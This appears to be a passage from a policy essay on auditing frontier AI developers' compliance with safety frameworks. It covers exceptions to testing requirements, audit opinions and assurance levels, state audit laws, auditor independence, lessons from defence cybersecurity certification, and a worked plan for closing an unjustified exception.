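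> In our opinion, the developer met the requirements of the Testing Standard that apply to it, or had valid exceptions, except in two respects. It kept no incident log, and it gave outside testers 8 working days instead of 20 under an unjustified exception. The model therefore does not conform to the standard.

Without the last sentence, the developer could use its auditor's words to make the kind of "except for" claim that CFA Institute bans.

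The missing log could lead to a worse opinion if the auditor needs it to check other requirements. Suppose the standard also requires the developer to repair serious faults within a week. The auditor would normally check this against the log, but would now have to reconstruct the incidents from customer complaints, security alerts and interviews. If a few requirements can't be checked this way, the auditor should add them to the "except for" list, but if most can't, the auditor should disclaim an opinion.

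The opinion also depends on what the developer has claimed. If it claimed that its model conforms to the standard, the auditor would have to give an adverse opinion, because one unmet requirement makes that claim false. If it published an accurate list of its failures, the auditor could give the list an unqualified opinion. An audit opinion should therefore begin by quoting the claim it covers. Otherwise the developer could advertise a clean audit without mentioning that the audited statement was a list of failures.

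### What each depth of audit can find

Two auditors can reach the same opinion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Their proposal covers a whole company's safety and security. The right-hand column below applies the levels to exceptions, based on the access and methods at each level.

| Level | Typical work | Which exception claims the auditor could verify |
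|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; tests through the model's ordinary interface, some internal documents and a few interviews | Whether the framework permits an exception on its face and whether its stated end date has passed; whether some technical substitutes work |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; records of decisions, samples of test logs, interviews across the company, repeats of some internal tests | Also whether approval came in time and the evidence supports the reason, in the areas examined; careless omissions from the register there |
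| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and relevant internal messages, with reviews of safety exceptions as they happen | Nearly all claims, including most exceptions that the developer tried to hide |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Also elaborate deception, such as a forged register with matching false records |

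At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most of what the developer says without checking it. If the developer in the example claimed that no earlier version of its model was available, the auditor would probably believe it. At AAL-2, the auditor could find the earlier version in the test logs or hear about it from an engineer. At any level, the auditor would discover that the incident log was missing as soon as they asked to see it.

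At AAL-2, the auditor still assumes that the areas examined are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A developer that deliberately hides an exception might therefore go undetected until AAL-3, which is not yet feasible. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment soon. Until then, auditors should not certify that a register is complete, because the evidence can support only a statement that they found no unrecorded exceptions in the areas they examined.

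Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they describe their uncertainty as very high. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Several of them work for organisations, including METR, that assess AI models and could gain from more auditing. But they are candid about how little the cheaper audits can detect, which people trying to sell audits would usually play down.

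They also argue that a certificate should lapse when the facts behind it change. A new exception often changes those facts. If a developer suspends a major safeguard the day after the auditor signs an opinion, customers should not still be relying on that opinion months later. The opinion should list the exceptions in force on its date, and the developer should have to tell the auditor about any new one.

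### Anthropic's two reviews

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy provides for two kinds of outside review. Under one, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could establish that the right people approved a decision on time but would not have to say whether the decision was good.

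The other kind is an external review of the substance of a Risk Report. Reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether they disagree with its main claims. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights. They may publish criticism, including of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they reveal nothing confidential.

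The full external review is mandatory only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. A heavily redacted report on a model that could help make biological weapons would therefore not trigger a mandatory review if the model fell short of the research threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. All four are part of the company's own governance, although the Trust is meant to be independent of management.

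Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, though the result may stay private. The Trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation, the individuals doing the work, nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic. These are good rules, but the policy does not apply them to the annual procedural review.

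Together, the two reviews could answer most of the auditor's six questions. The procedural reviewer could check approvals and dates, while the external reviewer could assess the reasons and the substitutes. But the external reviewer works mainly from Anthropic's report and answers to some follow-up questions, so may not notice what the report leaves out. Anthropic may also divide the report among several reviewers. If one reads about a gap in security and another reads about the safeguard that supposedly makes up for it, both may miss that the safeguard is inadequate.

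A model could also be in use for over a month before anyone reads the external reviewers' objections. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust. External reviewers receive it within a week of that, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier and may later require this.

As of its update on 26 May 2026, Anthropic's page about the policy listed no published third-party review of procedural compliance. Anthropic itself conducted the review of the policy's first year, which revealed the four shortfalls. A third party may have carried out a review that wasn't published, since the policy doesn't promise publication. Anthropic could easily add that promise, and without it the public has no way to learn what the reviewer found.

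### What new laws require

Illinois goes further than Anthropic by requiring an outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's transparency and safety-framework requirements, including the duty to follow its own framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this a first, with no equivalent in California or New York, but WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough.

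The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations with an explanation and rationale for each, and assess the developer's internal controls. The report is fairly close to a qualified opinion, since an auditor could find substantial compliance and still list deviations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

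The Illinois General Assembly did not say how auditors should treat an exception that a company's own framework allows. A developer that uses its exception procedure properly has probably complied, as under California's law, so there may be no deviation to report. An auditor could then publish a favourable report on a company with a dozen exceptions without mentioning them. Because an exception procedure is an internal control, auditors should use the report's assessment of internal controls to list every exception and say whether it was justified.

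TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the law would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations". The complaint has some merit, because the Act defines neither "substantially complied" nor "material". It also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, although Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. But developers can make the job much less subjective by writing clearer frameworks. For example, an auditor needs far less judgement to check whether testers had 20 days than to decide whether a test was "practicable".

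A Republican leader in the Illinois Senate worried that the state's AI bill would let his next-door neighbour act as an auditor. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, legislators then clarified who may do the work. The final text requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including experience working with people who have technical expertise in frontier AI safety.

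The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and insist that the auditor read them on its premises. These restrictions are reasonable for details of a weapon, but they make it harder for the auditor to compare the dates in a register with those in hundreds of emails, and for anyone else to check the auditor's work. Developers could let auditors take full notes and store the notes in a locked room on site.

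Two California bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). According to CIO Dive, SB 813 establishes how third-party organisations can check AI systems against state law, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Before SB 813 passed, a California State Assembly analysis described it as also covering assessments under an "advanced safety standard". If the final law kept that provision, state-approved auditors could become available to assess compliance with voluntary standards.

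The White House Accord is much looser because it has no common auditor or testing method. Two signatories could both announce successful audits even if one auditor spent a week reading documents and the other spent six months repeating tests. The companies have promised minimum standards for internal controls, which could usefully require an exception register and give auditors the right to see all of it.

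### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The lead auditor must sign the report. Brundage and colleagues say this requirement has improved results in financial auditing.

These rules prevent outright bribery, but auditors still hope to be hired again next year, and one that rejects too many exceptions may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. Staying below that threshold would be difficult in AI because there are so few large developers. A firm that audited only the Accord's six signatories, for equal fees, would get about 17 per cent of its income from each.

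The penalty for skipping an audit is also modest. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about what an AAL-2 audit might cost, and up to $3 million for each later one. The publicity would presumably hurt the developer more than the fines.

Brundage and colleagues want the industry to move towards payment models that do not make auditors depend on the companies they audit, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from someone other than the audited company. One option is for all developers to pay into a common fund and for a standards body to assign auditors for fixed terms. The Illinois law appears to allow this, since it permits a developer to pay its auditor but does not require it. The developer would still have to hire the auditor, but it could agree in advance to hire whichever qualified auditor the standards body picked.

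## How exceptions end and what follows if they do not

An auditor can find that an exception was unjustified, but that doesn't restore lost testing time. In the invented example, the outside testers still had only 8 days with the model instead of 20. Exception B is sound, but it expires on 31 March 2027, and the withheld biological results may be just as dangerous after that. The framework has to specify in advance what happens in both cases.

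### Five endings and who decides

| How the exception ends | What has to happen | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| The developer meets the requirement | It produces evidence that it now does what the text requires | An assessor who did not approve the exception |
| The exception expires | The end date passes | Nobody, because expiry is automatic |
| The approver renews it | The developer applies again with fresh evidence | The body that approved it, with at least one new member reading the file |
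| The requirement changes for everyone | The drafters amend the text | The standards body or, in a company framework, the board after outside comment |
| The developer loses the label | It misses its deadline or keeps making a false claim | Whoever owns the name of the standard |

Exceptions should expire automatically because a busy committee that has to vote to end one will probably leave it in place. If an exception lapses by itself, the developer has to ask for more time.

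A renewal request should explain what the developer has done since the last decision and why the obstacle remains. For Exception B, the two specialists could check whether the details they wanted to hide have since appeared in scientific journals. If some have, the developer can publish that part of the results, and the renewed exception should cover only the rest.

If an exception expires because the developer forgets to apply for a new one, the withheld results should be relabeled as an unmet requirement until the standards body grants a new exception. Expiry should not force the developer to publish advice on making weapons.

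### Conditional status in American defence contracting

The US Department of Defense has a detailed system for giving contractors extra time to meet cybersecurity requirements. The system is part of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which covers companies that handle sensitive government information. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, contains the rules. Level 2 of CMMC has 110 requirements. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it misses, depending on how much damage the gap could do.

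A contractor that misses some requirements can still get "conditional" status, and bid for contracts, if it meets three conditions:

- It scores at least 80 per cent of the maximum, which is 88 points.
- Each missed requirement is worth only 1 point. The one exception is encryption that works but lacks federal validation, which costs 3.
- It has met all six of the requirements that nobody may defer.

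The limit on points per requirement matters more than the total because it prevents a contractor with a high score from getting conditional status despite a serious failure. A contractor that misses a single five-point requirement scores 105 but can't get conditional status, while one that misses 22 one-point requirements can get it with a score of 88.

Five of the six requirements that contractors may not defer concern visitors, physical access, access logs, outside connections and publicly posted information. Each is worth only 1 point, but all five are part of Level 1, the most basic level, which allows no deferrals. The sixth is the system security plan, which describes the contractor's systems and how it protects them. Assessors cannot complete an assessment without an up-to-date plan. An auditor of an AI developer would similarly struggle without an incident log.

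The contractor then has 180 days to fix everything and pass a second assessment, which covers only the requirements it missed. A contracting rule in the Federal Register (2025) sets the same time limit. If an outside assessor did the first assessment, an outside assessor must also do the second. If the contractor fails, its status expires, the government can use its normal remedies under the contract, and the contractor can't win new contracts at that level until it earns a new status.

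A contractor gains no extra time by starting with conditional status, because its next full assessment is due three years after it receives that status. A senior official must also affirm the contractor's compliance after each assessment and every year.

The 180-day limit does not cover every shortfall. eCFR's *Acronyms and definitions* uses "enduring exception" for systems that cannot feasibly comply, such as some medical devices and test equipment. The contractor must describe the problem in its security plan but does not need a plan to fix it. A "temporary deficiency" has no standard time limit and usually arises after the contractor has met the requirement, for example when a software patch replaces validated encryption with a version that has not yet been validated.

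Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, assessors count a requirement as met despite an enduring exception if the contractor has documented it, and despite a temporary deficiency if the contractor is making progress on it. Drafters of AI rules shouldn't copy this approach. It is understandable for a hospital scanner that nobody can update, but an AI developer could raise its score by describing a shortfall as permanent. Even an exception with no foreseeable end needs a review date, because new equipment may remove the obstacle, as it often has on the power grid.

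Under CMMC's better rule, an alternative measure that the department has approved as equally effective counts as met only if the contractor's environment has not changed. Likewise, an AI developer's substitute measure should need new approval if the developer retrains the model or changes the safeguards the substitute depends on.

### What a voluntary scheme could copy

A voluntary AI scheme could copy most of this without a government buyer. It could list the requirements that nobody may defer, set a fixed deadline, and require a second assessment by someone as independent as the first assessor. It could also make a named executive sign the result.

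The scheme should probably leave out the points, because safety tests are hard to weight. It also needs a deadline shorter than 180 days, since a developer might replace its model within that time and never finish the missing work. It should let a developer defer each requirement only once per model, whereas CMMC does not appear to stop a contractor from seeking a second conditional status after the first expires.

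The scheme can't rely on the threat of losing defence contracts, but private customers could supply some of that pressure. A bank or hospital that buys access to a model could write the deadline into its contract and reserve the right to cancel if the developer misses it. This would work best if several large customers used the same clause, because a developer can more easily refuse one customer than many.

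### How AI frameworks handle unfinished work

OpenAI promises to assess its Frontier Governance Framework at least once every 12 months. If it finds that it is not following the EU's Code of Practice, it will "draft and implement a remediation plan". This is a real commitment because it requires OpenAI to carry out the plan as well as write it. But OpenAI sets no deadline for finishing the plan and names no consequence if the plan fails. It also does not promise to publish the plan, so customers might never learn that there was a problem.

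The promise also covers only the European code. OpenAI does not promise a remediation plan if it breaks its own framework, even though SB 53 requires it to follow that framework. The omission matters because OpenAI can remove a failure by rewriting its framework, which it cannot do with the European code.

In its questions and answers on the final Code, the European Commission said that if signatories did not fully implement every commitment immediately after signing, its AI Office would treat them as acting in good faith for the first year from 2 August 2025, and would not consider them to have broken the Code or reproach them for violating the AI Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* is more guarded. It states that the office "will not necessarily" consider such signatories to have broken their commitments, and it gives no end date.

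The leniency was reasonable at first, because the Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the legal duties began, and no company can rebuild its security in that time. But the FAQ does not ask signatories to list what they had not yet done or say when they would finish. A company that had barely started would therefore have counted as acting in good faith, just like one that needed only another month.

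Under the more specific wording, the leniency ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, test models, order corrective measures, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The European Commission gives developers a separate grace period, until 2 August 2027, to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the Act.

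Anthropic deals with unfinished work through its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to publicly grade its progress, report any goals it misses and keep old versions of the roadmap online. It also says it will "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them.

This rule rightly targets the temptation to lower a goal the company is about to miss, and few companies have put anything like it in writing. The word "simply" weakens it, because a company in that position can nearly always find another reason to lower the goal, such as a change in priorities, and that reason may even be true. Readers can still compare the old and new roadmaps to check whether the company lowered the goal before or after it fell behind.

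The first changes to the roadmap were unobjectionable. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two goals, which were to launch a set of ambitious security research projects and to finish an internal report on data retention. It replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects. These will be a better test, because launching a project is fairly easy.

### Amending a framework without erasing a breach

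A developer that misses a requirement may be tempted to amend it, as the changes Anthropic made to its policy in 2025 and 2026 illustrate. Some amendments are improvements, so a ban would be foolish. Three rules would make it much harder to use an amendment to hide a failure:

1. The developer publishes any change that loosens a requirement at least 30 days before it takes effect.
2. The change log gives the old text, the new text and the reason, and names every exception or unmet requirement that the change would affect.
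3. The old text governs any model whose pre-release testing has begun, and any exception already in force. A past breach remains a breach.

OpenAI allows itself up to 30 days after a material update to publish the changes and its reasons, and Anthropic promises to publish a change by the day it takes effect. Neither promise guarantees outsiders time to object before a new rule applies.

A marked-up comparison of the old and new texts also helps readers. Anthropic provides one for several versions of its policy, but its list of versions had none for the rewrite of February 2026. A comparison would have been nearly unreadable because the two documents are completely different. After a rewrite, a developer should instead publish a table showing whether it has kept, weakened or dropped each old requirement.

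Fast-moving risks are the best argument against a notice period. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and it revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in that time because the threshold was hard to define. A company that discovers a new danger should not have to wait a month before responding. If a required test has become useless, running it for another month also wastes time that staff could spend on a better one.

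The notice period would apply only to changes that loosen a requirement, so a developer could tighten one at once in response to a new danger. A change loosens a requirement if some conduct that broke the old text would satisfy the new one. By this definition, replacing an outdated test counts as loosening, even if the new test is much better. In that case, the developer can ask for a short exception and offer the new test as its substitute measure. It then gets an answer quickly, and the exception ends when the amendment takes effect.

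Some updates tighten one rule and loosen another. Anthropic's July 2026 update, for instance, tightened the rule on redactions but loosened the one on sharing full Risk Reports with staff. Under the three rules, Anthropic could have introduced the redaction change immediately and the sharing change a month later.

The EU's Code has a further protection, because no signatory can amend it alone. If the text changes, signatories receive the new version and an invitation to sign it.

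### What repeated exceptions reveal

A standards body should look for patterns in its register, because the same exception can mean very different things depending on who claims it.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Most developers claim it for the same reason, and reviewers agree | The requirement needs something scarce or not yet possible | Rewrite the requirement or postpone its start date |
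| Most developers claim it for different reasons | The wording is too broad or unclear | Clarify the requirement or split it |
| One developer claims it repeatedly and the others comply | The developer has not planned for the requirement or does not want to pay for it | Refuse the next renewal |
| Nobody claims it | The requirement is easy to meet, or developers are not recording their departures | Check a sample of developers |

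The body could review a requirement whenever half of the developers it covers have an exception, or when one developer asks for a third renewal. Setting these thresholds in advance matters more than their exact values. Developers might then claim exceptions to get a requirement rewritten, so the body should count only claims that an independent reviewer has upheld.

If a substitute measure has worked as well as the original requirement, the drafters can let every developer choose between them. They should be much more reluctant to lower the requirement to whatever developers already do. If most developers give outside testers 8 days, for example, that shows what is convenient for developers. To learn how long testers need, the drafters should ask what testers who had more time found in the second and third weeks.

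When nobody can meet an important requirement, the drafters could turn it into a public goal with a review date and say plainly that no developer has achieved it. This is more honest than granting everyone the same exception each year.

### Sanctions and the risk that members leave

If expulsion is the only penalty, a standards body will hardly ever use it, as Responsible Care's first decade suggests. Smaller penalties are easier to impose, and a body could increase them in steps:

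1. It sends a private notice with a deadline of 10 working days, for faults such as a late register entry.
2. It publishes the fault and the developer's reply.
3. It changes the model's label to "does not conform".
4. It suspends the developer's right to use the standard's name for any of its models.
5. It expels the developer and publishes its reasons.

The body should start at the third step or higher if a developer conceals an exception or skips a test for a catastrophic risk, because a private warning would be far too weak.

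A developer can avoid all these penalties by leaving the scheme. A scheme that lost two or three of the few large AI developers might not survive, and its staff will know this when they consider penalizing a large member.

Members have less reason to leave a framework if leaving has consequences. Signatories may withdraw from the EU's Code at any time, but the AI Act still applies to them. The Commission expects developers outside the Code to explain how their own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that these developers may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. A purely voluntary scheme has no such law behind it, but it can at least keep a departing member's open exceptions on its website, withdraw the label on the day the member leaves, and require the developer to complete the missing work before it rejoins.

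The body should be willing to lose some members, because a member that ignores the rules and keeps the label misleads customers about every other member too. It should try to keep a developer that is late but making progress, and let go of one that refuses to do the work.

A company that wrote its own framework has no membership to lose. It can instead commit in advance to automatic consequences, such as changing its conformance statement and delaying its next release until it finishes the overdue work. Its board could still cancel the delay, but under the amendment rules it would have to do so publicly.

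### A closing plan for Exception A

Suppose the auditor in the invented example rejects Exception A on Monday 2 November 2026. The developer now has an unmet requirement, and the standards body gives it 30 working days to make up the missing 12 days of outside testing. Counting every weekday as a working day, the deadline is 14 December.

| Date | What the developer must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
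| 2 November | Change the label to "1 excepted, 2 unmet", accept no new customers for version 1.0, and keep its weights private | Standards body |
| 16 November | Give the testers access again, on the terms they had before release | Testers |
| 1 December | Complete the twelfth day of access | Testers' timesheets |
| 8 December | Publish the testers' conclusions, without hazardous details | Standards body |
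| 14 December | Show that it has repaired any serious fault the testers found | Auditor |

If the developer finishes the testing on time, it may accept new customers again. But version 1.0 still does not conform, and would not even with an incident log, because the standard required the testing before release. The label can also state that the developer completed the missing testing by 1 December.

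If the testers find a fault that will take longer to repair, the developer can ask for an extension before 14 December. It has to supply the testers' report and a new date, and the restrictions on new customers and weights stay in place.

If the date passes without an extension, the standards body suspends the developer's right to use the standard's name for all its models and publishes the reason. The developer must tell its existing customers within three working days. The body can't take the model off the market, but customers whose contracts allow it can leave.

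The developer can conform with the next version. To release version 1.1 on Monday 1 March 2027, it must give the testers access to the release version by 1 February. If it gives them access a week late, the release moves to 8 March.
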